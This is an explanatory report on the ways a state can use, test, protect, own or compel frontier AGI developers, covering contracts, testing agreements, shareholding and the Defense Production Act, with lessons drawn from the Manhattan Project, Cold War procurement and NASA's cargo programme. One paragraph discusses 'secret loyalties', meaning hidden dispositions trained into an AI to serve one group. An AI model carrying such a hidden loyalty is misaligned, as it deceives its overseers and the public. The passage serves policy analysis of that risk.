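# Government involvement in AGI development through contracts and partnerships instead of a single state-run project

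## What the state wants from AGI, and the ways it can get it

Government involvement in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers everything a state does to use, inspect, protect, own or direct the most advanced AI. Private companies build that AI, but armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use it and worry about who else might get it. A government can take over the work and run it as a state project, or it can leave the work with the companies and buy from them, test their systems, help guard them, take shares in them, or compel them by law. Most examples so far are American because most of the leading companies are American.

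AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed threshold for this, and lawmakers have mostly not tried to set one. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee of senior officials to plan for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and to assess whether adversaries are pursuing them. The text is listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). It defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to decide for itself what counts as AGI. In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act that contained the provision, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public record by 30 June 2026 of whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee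 had met.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2026. California's law on these companies instead uses a fixed threshold. According to the National Law Review, it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenues above $500 million. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but as computing gets cheaper, more companies will pass it with models far less capable than the leading ones. The relative definition is therefore more useful for identifying who has the most advanced AI.

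In a single project, also called centralisation, a country or alliance allows only one organisation to develop the most advanced AI, usually under state direction. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first nuclear bomb. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The state would not have to own the organisation, since it could license a single company and forbid the rest. A government can also involve itself deeply in AI without reducing the number of developers.

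### Five national security interests

Most plainly, the state wants to use AGI. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". He gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could take on new models quickly from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable a system that American forces depend on, or change it materially without the government's approval. An army that has built its logistics around a model has an obvious reason to ask for this. But it also means that the state wants the technology on its own terms, which will sooner or later bring it into conflict with a developer that has different ones.

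The state wants early knowledge so that it can find out what a model can do before criminals and foreign governments do. Trump had addressed part of this three days before in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register. Under the order, agencies design a classified test of models' skill at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing a licensing system.

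Congress has given the Pentagon until June 2027 to complete a standard method for assessing the models it uses, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Basumallik and colleagues object that this is too slow, because developers release new models many times a year. They also point out that "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users, which may well include the most powerful ones.

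A third interest is protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the research. In the June memorandum Trump ordered agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, in which officials may share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff and strengthen the security of data centres. The partnerships also cover "distillation attacks", in which an outsider asks a model many questions and trains an imitation on the answers, without needing to steal the weights. Congress assigned the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance against theft or sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare reported, and told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI companies it contracts with.

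Denying AGI to rivals takes more than guarding the model weights, because a rival can also build its own model. Governments therefore restrict the inputs needed to build one. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how US control over AI companies might grow, gives the example of the 2022 export controls, with which the Biden administration began to limit Chinese access to advanced chips. It also lists ways to restrict customers, from identity checks to bans on sales to certain foreign buyers. However, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the harder Washington works to deny AI to China, the more reason Beijing has to treat every American developer as an arm of the American state and to pull its own companies closer.

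The state's last interest is preventing dangerous uses of AI, such as attacks on computer networks or the making of biological weapons. Part of this is ordinary policing. Under the June order, for example, the attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Another part is deciding who may have a model at all. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organisations. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that does this has already conceded the central premise behind state control. That seems to go too far, because Anthropic conceded that somebody should restrict such a model, but not that a government should do it. The state can also misuse AI. Trump's memorandum forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but it makes commanders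 and agency heads responsible for compliance, so the executive mostly supervises itself on this point.

These interests conflict. Wide use inside government gives more people access to a model, and any of them might leak it. Early testing means handing over a model when it is most worth stealing, which is presumably why the June order attaches conditions on confidentiality and insider risk to the 30 days.

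### Forms of involvement, from loosest to tightest

A government can pursue the five interests through at least six kinds of relationship. As a customer, it buys access to a model that the company built mainly for other people. As a research client, it pays the company for work that the market would not have produced, such as adapting a model to classified data. As a testing partner, it examines a model, usually before release, without buying anything. Google and Microsoft were among the companies that had agreed by May 2026 to give the federal government access for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

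The state can own part of the company as a shareholder. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes small non-voting stakes and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, as the mildest forms of state shareholding. A government-owned, contractor-operated facility is a plant or laboratory that the state owns and pays a private body to run, as the United States does with its nuclear weapons laboratories. In a nationalised project, the state owns the developer outright and runs it.

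| Form | Who owns | Who pays | Who directs | Who has access | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State as customer | Private investors | Investors for development, the state for its own use | The company; the state directs its own use within the contract | The state and all other customers | Either side, before signing |
| Company as research contractor | Private investors; the contract settles rights in the results | The state, for the commissioned work | The state sets the aim, the company chooses the method | The state, and others if the contract allows | Either side, before signing |
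| State as testing partner | Private investors | The company for the model, the state for most of its testing | The company decides on release, the state on its tests | A limited group of officials, often before release | The company, while testing is voluntary |
| State as shareholder | Private investors and the state | Investors, and the state if it buys its shares | The board; the state only as far as its votes or seats reach | Shares alone give no access to models | The board, against a minority holder |
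| Company as operator of a state-owned facility | The state | The state | The state sets the mission, the company runs daily work | The state and those it admits | The company can give up the contract; the facility stays |
| Nationalised project | The state | The state | The state | The state and those it admits | No company; only officials, staff, legislators and courts |

The rows are ordered by how much the state owns and can formally command, which is a poor guide to how much influence it has in practice. A large customer can threaten to leave, and Trump's memorandum made that threat official policy. Under it, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its principles, and any exception lasts a year at most. A government that held only a non-voting 5 per cent stake in the same company could not make that threat. A government can also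 occupy several rows at once. Kalash, who favours limited public stakes, warns that a state that is shareholder, customer and regulator may treat a company it partly owns leniently, and therefore wants a separate fund to hold the shares.

The last column should not be taken too literally either. Statutes such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of others, can take away a company's right to refuse in any row. Informal pressure also works. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models and continuous consultation around major launches, although the June order has made neither compulsory.

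A state can therefore control access to a model without owning the model or its developer, as the US government did with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic had judged its Fable 5 model, a public version of Mythos 5, ready for release. The government then directed a temporary restriction on access to it. By Anthropic's account, officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but gave the company no specifics. In The Cairo Review's reading, it was unclear which agency had the authority to decide whether a model should be released, and officials, Anthropic and its cloud provider seem to have improvised.

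### Three questions about concentration of power

Every form in the table also shifts power between companies and the executive (the president and the departments under him). Concentration of power means that fewer independent actors can check whoever holds the most advanced AI, whether that is a company, the executive or a small group inside either. The term combines three questions that can have quite different answers.

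Rival developers have the expertise to notice when one of them is hiding something, and a motive to say so. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, applies this to secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions trained into an AI system to serve one person or group. With a single project, fewer outsiders would be capable of finding one. Competing developers also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, so more of the capability reaches the rest of the world.

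The number of AGI projects may affect how independent developers are of the executive. Forethought expects every AGI project to work closely with the US government, but reasons that fewer projects would mean tighter integration with each, since official attention is limited (there is only one president). This argument is less convincing for contracts than for joint management, because a department can write one standard clause for ten suppliers about as easily as for one.

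The concentration of power depends partly on how many people, inside the executive or a company, must agree before AI systems are used. An order that needs thousands of soldiers or clerks can fail if they refuse to carry it out. An AI system that does their work removes that check unless somebody replaces it with a second signature, a court's approval, a board vote or a supplier's terms of use. Under Trump's memorandum, buying from several vendors helps keep several developers in business, but the rule that no company may be able to disable a system removes one party that could have refused. There is a real argument for the rule, since a company able to switch off an army's equipment in wartime would itself hold a great deal of unchecked power. The rule's effect on the concentration of power therefore depends on who within the executive can still refuse.

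A country might have five frontier developers that all depend on one department's contracts and must all let a handful of officials use their models as they please. It would look healthy if judged only by the number of companies. Another country might have a single developer that answers to a legislature and needs approval from several people for any serious use. Neither arrangement is obviously safe, and their dangers differ.

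The central question is whether a government can serve the five interests while several independent developers remain. Having several suppliers seems to help the state use AGI, and the White House complains of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Protecting weights is harder with several developers, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded of several comparable models. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. Forethought answers that a single project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that the state could supply or require strong security at several companies. It reaches no firm view on which of these effects is larger.

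## Strategic technology built by contractors, 1942 to 2020

The United States has bought strategic technology from private organisations for more than eighty years, which provides some evidence of how this affects a government and its suppliers. Four useful cases are the atomic bomb, the weapons of the Cold War, the defence mergers of the 1990s, and NASA's cargo flights to the International Space Station. They differ in how the government paid, how many suppliers it kept, and who could refuse.

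### The Manhattan Project

The army directed the Manhattan Project, but firms and universities built and ran most of it. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took command in September 1942, under a Military Policy Committee with one member each from the army, the navy and the civilian Office of Scientific Research and Development. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), puts spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

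The project was centrally directed but pursued several methods at once. In November 1942 the committee dropped one way of enriching uranium and moved three other processes straight to full-scale plants, two for enriching uranium and one for making plutonium in reactors. Each plant had its own contractors. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Stone & Webster designed and built the electromagnetic plant, and Tennessee Eastman ran it with equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric and others. The Kellex Corporation designed the gaseous diffusion plant, which cost $512 million according to the Historical Marker Project's *K-25 the Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, and a Union Carbide company was its first operator. These firms mostly did different jobs. Groves could make one process compete with another, but he could not easily replace a contractor halfway through.

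For the plutonium plants he wanted the chemical company DuPont, and he told its executives that no other firm could do the job. DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research and concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely. The company took the job anyway. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the contract required the government to pay the costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, let it keep any patents, and protected DuPont against losses and liabilities. Critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War, and its leaders did not want to be called that again. They insisted on complete control of the work, which left the Chicago scientists who had begun it in a subordinate role. None of these terms gave DuPont a say over what the army did with the plutonium.

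Groves also depended on DuPont for advice. In November 1942 he appointed a four-man committee to review the competing processes. Three of its members came from DuPont, which he was trying to recruit to run one of the processes. The committee ranked a different process, gaseous diffusion, first, so there is no sign that these members favoured their employer. However, a government that needs a prospective contractor's advice on which technology to buy cannot easily check that advice.

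The University of California held the contract for the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos but had very little control over it. Seidel, in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, suggests that the contract was an afterthought, since Groves already had a director, a site and much of the equipment before anyone negotiated it. Groves had wanted a military laboratory, but some of the scientists he needed would work only for a civilian one. The compromise was to run it under the university's name, with staff who would start as civilians and become officers no earlier than January 1944. Robert Bacher, a senior physicist, submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day of the change, but the change never happened. The university's governing board, the Regents, did not know the project's purpose, and their secretary, Robert Underhill, heard only that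 it would never employ more than 250 people. In Seidel's judgement, the university supplied procurement and personnel services for decades without directing the work "in any meaningful way".

Contractors could refuse to sign, and some tried to leave afterwards. DuPont asked to be replaced in September 1945, turned down the secretary of war's plea to stay, and was determined to be out by the end of October 1946. Its wish to leave gave it little power over the programme, because the government owned the plutonium plant at Hanford and could hand it to General Electric. DuPont returned in 1950 to build new reactors at Savannah River, after insisting on full responsibility for them and a letter from President Truman confirming that national security required it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was again one dollar. The University of California also wanted to stop running Los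 Alamos after the war. It stayed nominally in charge, largely because its leading physicist, Ernest Lawrence, was seeking government money for a new particle accelerator, which he got.

Few people in the government outside a small circle could object. Gosling writes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics, as long as he had the White House behind him, and calls this a blessing in disguise. Secrecy probably did speed up the work, but it also kept most of the people who might have refused to take part from knowing what they were working on. Many of the workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

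The project also needed outside help. President Roosevelt had excluded the navy from the bomb effort, and in 1942 the project's scientific leaders had judged that navy scientist Philip Abelson's method would take too long. Abelson continued with navy money. By the spring of 1944 both uranium plants at Oak Ridge were in serious trouble. Groves, who had not kept up with the navy's research, learned from a letter that Abelson was building his own plant, and ordered a much larger copy built within ninety days. One example does not prove much, and a second programme competes for scarce staff and materials, but this is a fairly direct case of an independent effort preserving an option that the central one had passed over.

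After the war the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over the plants and laboratories and kept private bodies running them. Union Carbide ran diffusion plants at Oak Ridge and at Paducah in Kentucky. The commission chose a subsidiary of the tyre maker Goodyear to run a third plant, in Ohio, according to Y-12's *A look back at Union Carbide's [first] 20 Years in Nuclear Energy* (2012). In 1952 the government added a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, which the University of California also operated. The state thus spread the work over several organisations but remained the sole owner and customer.

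### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts in the Cold War

DuPont's agreement was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The government pays what the work costs, within rules on which costs count, and adds a fee that the two sides settle at the start. In a firm-fixed-price contract it pays one sum, whatever the work turns out to cost. Between the two lie incentive contracts, in which both sides share any saving or overrun. One formula covers all three:

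profit = F + s × (T − C)

Here T is the cost both sides expect, C is the actual cost, F is the profit if C equals T, and s is the contractor's share of the difference. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract has s = 0 and a firm-fixed-price contract has s = 1. Suppose a firm expects to build a radar for $100 million and earn $8 million.

| Actual cost | Cost-plus (s = 0) | Shared (s = 0.5) | Fixed price (s = 1) |
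|---|---|---|---|
| $80m | Profit $8m; state pays $88m | Profit $18m; state pays $98m | Profit $28m; state pays $108m |
| $100m | Profit $8m; state pays $108m | Profit $8m; state pays $108m | Profit $8m; state pays $108m |
| $130m | Profit $8m; state pays $138m | Loss $7m; state pays $123m | Loss $22m; state pays $108m |

Under a cost-plus contract, a manager who finds a way to save $20 million earns the firm nothing, and may even hurt it, because the next contract will probably start from a lower estimate. Under a fixed price the firm keeps the whole saving, so a fixed price seems the better choice, but only if somebody can estimate the cost. DuPont could hardly have named a sensible price for a reactor that its own engineers doubted would work in time. A firm that bears such a risk will ask for a very high price or decline the work. If it signs, it may skimp wherever the contract is vague.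 And if the government changes its requirements, the two sides must negotiate a new price after the firm's competitors are gone.

Cost-plus contracts need auditors to check the bills and officials to follow the work. This oversight helps the state monitor and influence the project, but new suppliers have to learn how the system works. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, lists high compliance costs and the need for deep expertise in defence contracting among the barriers to entry, along with the billions of dollars a new shipyard would cost. Rules that protect taxpayers on one contract can therefore reduce the number of bidders for later contracts.

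By 1961 this way of buying had produced a permanent arms industry. In his farewell address that January, President Eisenhower warned against the "acquisition of unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex" (DocsTeach, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*). A supplier can gain influence without seeking it, because officials who cannot do without it will consider its survival whenever they decide what to buy. Eisenhower was worried about suppliers' power over the state, whereas the Manhattan Project had mainly raised the problem of the state's power over suppliers. Eisenhower (1961), in *Transcript of President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, also asked for a balance between the private and the public economy, and cautioned against the belief that "some spectacular and costly action" could solve every current difficulty.

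### From 51 prime contractors to 5

During the 1990s the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that sign directly with the government for large systems, fell from 51 to 5. The survivors were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) repeats this count from a federal commission of 2002, and adds figures for ten types of weapon, of which these are six:

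| Type of system | US suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Across all ten types, counting a firm once for each type it makes, the number of suppliers fell from 62 in 1990 to 31 in 1998 and 25 in 2020. Most of the fall happened in the first eight years, and the number did not recover when military budgets grew again after 2001.

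Such counts depend on how one draws the categories. Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, questions the usual ways of measuring competition, and the department's table gives some reason to. Its row for expendable launch vehicles lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin in 2020. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had been flying for ten years by then, but the table presumably omits it because it is partly reusable.

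The government caused much of the consolidation, because it is the only buyer and its budget largely determines how many sellers survive. A study that the Department of Defense cites found that mergers and acquisitions averaged $10 to $11 billion a year when defence spending was falling, against $4.5 billion in the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001. Major programmes are also rare, so a firm that loses one competition may wait years for the next, and it often cannot afford to keep its designers employed until then.

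The department reports that studies have found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices, although one would expect a buyer with three possible suppliers to pay more than a buyer with thirteen. The lack of a correlation may be because the department is often the only customer and can inspect a contractor's costs, or because each generation of weapons differs so much from the last that nobody can compare the prices properly. The department worries more about supply failures, weaker incentives to innovate, and contractors that keep the technical data a rival would need to maintain or upgrade their systems.

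The buyer also loses bargaining power after the first award. While several firms are bidding, the department can play them off against each other. Afterwards the winner has the designs, tools and trained staff, and the department often has to extend the contract without competition. Over the ten years to 2021, an average of 54 per cent of contract money went to contracts with at least two bidders. For major weapons and equipment, the share was usually 15 to 40 per cent. Measured by number of contracts, the overall rate is above 90 per cent, but that gives a lawn-mowing contract the same weight as one for a fighter aircraft.

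The government can still block a merger, but the Defense Department cannot do so on its own authority. It assesses the deal and advises the antitrust agencies. In February 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its purchase of the engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. The Heritage Foundation recounts the case with some unease about the government's role. When a prime contractor buys a supplier, the number of prime contractors stays the same, but the buyer may be able to withhold a vital part from the others. To bring in new suppliers, the department wants to make more use of other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most procurement rules.

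### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA tried to create suppliers to replace the space shuttle's cargo flights. From 2006 it paid companies fixed sums for agreed milestones, such as completing a design review or a test flight. The companies had to raise money of their own and kept the vehicles they built. NASA first chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler failed to raise its share of the money, so NASA ended their agreement in 2007 and brought in Orbital Sciences the following year. Ending the agreement cost NASA fairly little because it had paid only for completed milestones. SpaceX and Orbital both eventually delivered cargo to the International Space Station.

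The usual evidence that this saved money is a comparison in NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). NASA staff used a cost model shared with the Air Force and first estimated that developing Falcon 9 would cost $3,977 million with NASA's traditional approach and $1,695 million with a more commercial one. (The items behind the second figure add up to about $1,659 million, so someone probably swapped two digits.) After visiting SpaceX, they corrected their data on the rocket and ran the model again, which gave $1,383 million for a cost-plus contract and $443 million for a fixed-price one.

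In the last two figures, the cost-plus estimate is about three times the fixed-price one, partly because it includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and contingency that the fixed-price estimate leaves out. Without those items it comes to about $900 million, closer to twice the fixed-price estimate. The staff also set the model's inputs to reflect stable requirements, an efficient team and no government oversight in the fixed-price case, and the opposite in the cost-plus case. The comparison therefore shows how much NASA thought these conditions mattered, but cannot show that the form of contract produces them.

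SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. The company said in a statement carried by SpaceNews that it had developed Falcon 9 for just over $300 million, and NASA thought SpaceX's workforce numbers supported the claim. NASA's revised fixed-price estimate was $299.9 million, excluding two test rockets. That is very close, but NASA had revised the model's inputs after talking to SpaceX, so the estimate is hardly independent confirmation. It still seems safe to conclude that the rocket cost much less to develop than it would have under a traditional programme. SpaceX attributed much of the saving to doing the work in-house, and estimated that every dollar it sent to subcontractors really cost it three to five dollars. If this is right, part of the saving came from using fewer suppliers.

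In November 2010 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that NASA expected to certify the new space station cargo rockets for its science missions too, but had not yet worked out in detail what it would cost to solve the technical problems. From 2020 SpaceX also carried NASA's astronauts. NASA had hired Boeing as a second supplier for that work, but Boeing flew no crew until June 2024, and its capsule then returned without them, leaving NASA with only one working supplier.

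The government and SpaceX depended on each other. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Musk replied that the company would retire the capsule NASA relied on, then withdrew the threat within hours. Under the milestone agreements NASA could stop paying a firm that failed, but it had no comparable leverage over a firm that had succeeded and owned the only working American vehicle.

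### What carries over to AI

In the nuclear and weapons cases, the state was the main buyer and often the only one. By contrast, private investors pay for most frontier AI development, and the companies sell to businesses and the public. The Pentagon's budget largely determined how many missile makers there were, but it cannot do the same for frontier AI developers. If the Pentagon bought from five developers, each would gain some revenue and prestige, but this probably could not save one whose investors had lost confidence in it. A cut in Pentagon spending would not force the others to merge, either.

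Private money should also make it easier for a developer to refuse, but the precedents support this only in part. DuPont had plenty of other business, took no profit from the bomb, and could leave when it liked, yet its departure changed almost nothing because the government owned Hanford. SpaceX owns its rockets and capsules, so its threat to withdraw them was serious. Ownership of the asset seems to matter at least as much as the source of the money. Most frontier developers are closer to SpaceX, since they hold the model weights and can stop supplying updates. This helps explain why the White House wants terms that prevent a company from disabling a system that American forces use. If the government had a copy of the weights on its own computers, a developer would be somewhat closer to DuPont's position, although the government would still need the company for the next model.

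A company with private income can still depend on the state for other things. The university stayed at Los Alamos because it wanted government support for Lawrence's accelerator, an unrelated project. An AI developer may want power for its data centres, export licences or warnings about foreign spies, and officials could make any of these conditional on its cooperation with military work, even without using the Defense Production Act.

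Cost-plus contracts are less of a problem for AI. A department that buys access to an existing model does not pay for its development and can compare prices. The problem returns when the department commissions research, because then neither side knows the cost in advance.

Lock-in carries over to AI more readily, though perhaps in a weaker form. A military aircraft stays in service for decades, whereas developers release new models several times a year, so the department has far more chances to switch. That helps only if it has kept its software and data in a form that another company's model can use. The department should also check how much of its money and important work is open to competition, since a long list of approved suppliers would be as poor a measure of this as the Pentagon's 90 per cent.

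Secrecy may be the most important parallel with AGI development, since it does not depend on who pays. The Regents held the contract for Los Alamos without knowing what the laboratory was for. A company's board could similarly be unaware of how the government was using its model if only a few cleared employees knew. The physicists had more influence than the Regents because Groves could not replace them, and their refusal to work as soldiers kept the laboratory civilian. AI researchers have similar influence while their skills are scarce, but they will lose some of it if AI systems take over their work.

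## The legal tools for buying, directing and compelling

The wartime contractors could refuse to sign, and SpaceX could threaten to stop flying. Whether a frontier developer can do the same depends on which law the government uses, because only some legal tools require the company's signature. The constitutional rule on taking property dates from 1791, the Defense Production Act from 1950, and the Pentagon's flexible contracts for prototypes from the 1990s.

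### Taking property, and the steel seizure of 1952

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set the amount at what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller at the time of the taking. An owner who has received too little, or nothing, can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but the remedy is normally money rather than the return of the property.

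Model weights probably count as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had given to a regulator, the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. If officials copied a developer's weights, the developer would lose only its exclusive control over them. That loss would be hard to price because frontier weights are rarely sold. It might be small if the government kept its copy to itself, and very large if the copy reached a competitor. Compensation would depend on the developer's loss, not on the weights' value to the government.

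The executive needs legal authority to take private property, even if it pays compensation. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against the president, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the order needed a basis in a statute or in the Constitution, and he found neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

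Later courts have relied more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. It says a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized a frontier developer by executive order alone would probably be in the weakest position. The original Defense Production Act let presidents requisition property, and it was one of two seizure statutes that Black mentioned and Truman had not used. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court could well read this as a decision that presidents should not have it.

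The other statute, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces and take over the plant of a firm that refuses. Congress wrote it with factories in mind. A government lawyer might argue that a data centre is a plant and that a military version of a model is an article, but no court has decided either point. If the argument succeeded, the company could not stop the seizure and could only dispute the price.

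### Priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other work, whenever he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The government pays for what it orders, and the company gets legal protection if other customers sue over delays. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

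Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this finding as a condition for using Title I at all. The statute's wording requires it only for control of general distribution, so an ordinary priority order seems not to need it.

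Title I applies most easily to computing capacity. Cloud providers already rent out their machines, and the Act defines services broadly enough to include work needed for defence programmes. A priority order would move the government to the front of the queue. Officials could go much further by using allocation to direct scarce chips or data-centre time to one developer. Its rivals might then fall behind, even if the state had not bought a share or closed a laboratory. This is probably the Act's most direct route to a single project. A president would have to make the scarcity finding for chips, but courts rarely second-guess such judgements in defence matters.

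Access to a model is also straightforward if the government accepts the company's normal terms. It is harder if the government wants the model without the developer's restrictions on uses such as domestic mass surveillance. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the customer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". A developer would argue that its use restrictions are such terms. The government would reply that the phrase refers to prices and payment, and that a supplier cannot set military policy through its contracts. A developer that had already relaxed its restrictions for one agency would have a weaker case. The Commerce Department could also rewrite the rule.

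Retraining a model is the hardest case. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model without its usual safeguards may well be a different product. But the statute outranks the rules, and it allows an order to anyone the president finds "capable" of performing it. In March 2020 President Trump used the Act to direct that General Motors, a car maker, produce ventilators. The company was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm and did not challenge the order, so no court ruled on how far the power extends. A developer could also object on free-speech grounds, arguing that its choices about a model's answers are a form of expression, but courts have not settled that question either.

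Officials would also need the staff's cooperation. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so the president can order a company to do the work but cannot order a particular researcher to stay and do it. This gives researchers leverage similar to what the Los Alamos physicists had.

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued that whether the Act authorizes this depends on what the government is demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. Published accounts of the threat differ on what it demanded. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a threat to use the software without the company's agreement, while the law firm Jones Walker describes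 an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product". The government has a reasonable argument for the first demand and a much weaker one for the second.

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would let the president use Title I only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The restriction may be weaker than it looks, because presidents often declare national emergencies themselves. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill.

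### Production funding

Title III lets the government help companies expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, advance commitments to buy, and subsidies. No company has to accept. The president must normally determine first that the product is essential to national defence and that industry will not supply enough of it in time without help.

Section 303, which covers purchases and subsidies, also requires the president to notify Congress of the shortfall, and spending more than $50 million on one shortfall requires an act of Congress. He can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or when he judges that the shortfall would severely impair national defence. The Congressional Research Service notes that presidents have used the waiver "with some regularity". Trump used it for a series of energy projects in April 2026. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense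 Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that on 22 October he determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defence, and the law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) records that he again waived the requirements.

Officials could plausibly use the funding power to pay for chip factories, electrical equipment or power stations for data centres, since the Act's definition of national defence includes energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. They might also use it to pay for a military version of a model, although the Pentagon has easier ways to buy one. They cannot use it to force a developer to hand over a model or retrain it.

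Congress still controls the total through the budget. It provided at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the Act from the 2020 fiscal year onwards, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the 2027 fiscal year alone. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to subsidise favoured industries. The oil memorandum fits his description fairly well. In July 2025 the Pentagon used section 303 to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the mining company MP Materials, although the section does not explicitly mention shares.

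The House bill would remove the president's waiver, making it harder for presidents to keep Congress uninformed. It would also remove the requirement for an act of Congress above the spending threshold, so Congress would lose its formal chance to reject a large project before the money was spent.

### Information and voluntary agreements

Title VII also lets the president demand whatever information he considers necessary to administer the Act, and lets his officials inspect records and property. President Biden relied on this authority in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they tested its safety and protected its weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

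The power to collect information covers reporting on models and computing capacity fairly well. Demanding the weights themselves as "information" and then using the model would stretch that power, because the information has to serve the administration of the Act. The law also requires officials to keep most of what they collect confidential. The maximum fine for not complying is $10,000, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, though the possibility of prison might deter its managers. The House bill would raise the fine to $100,000.

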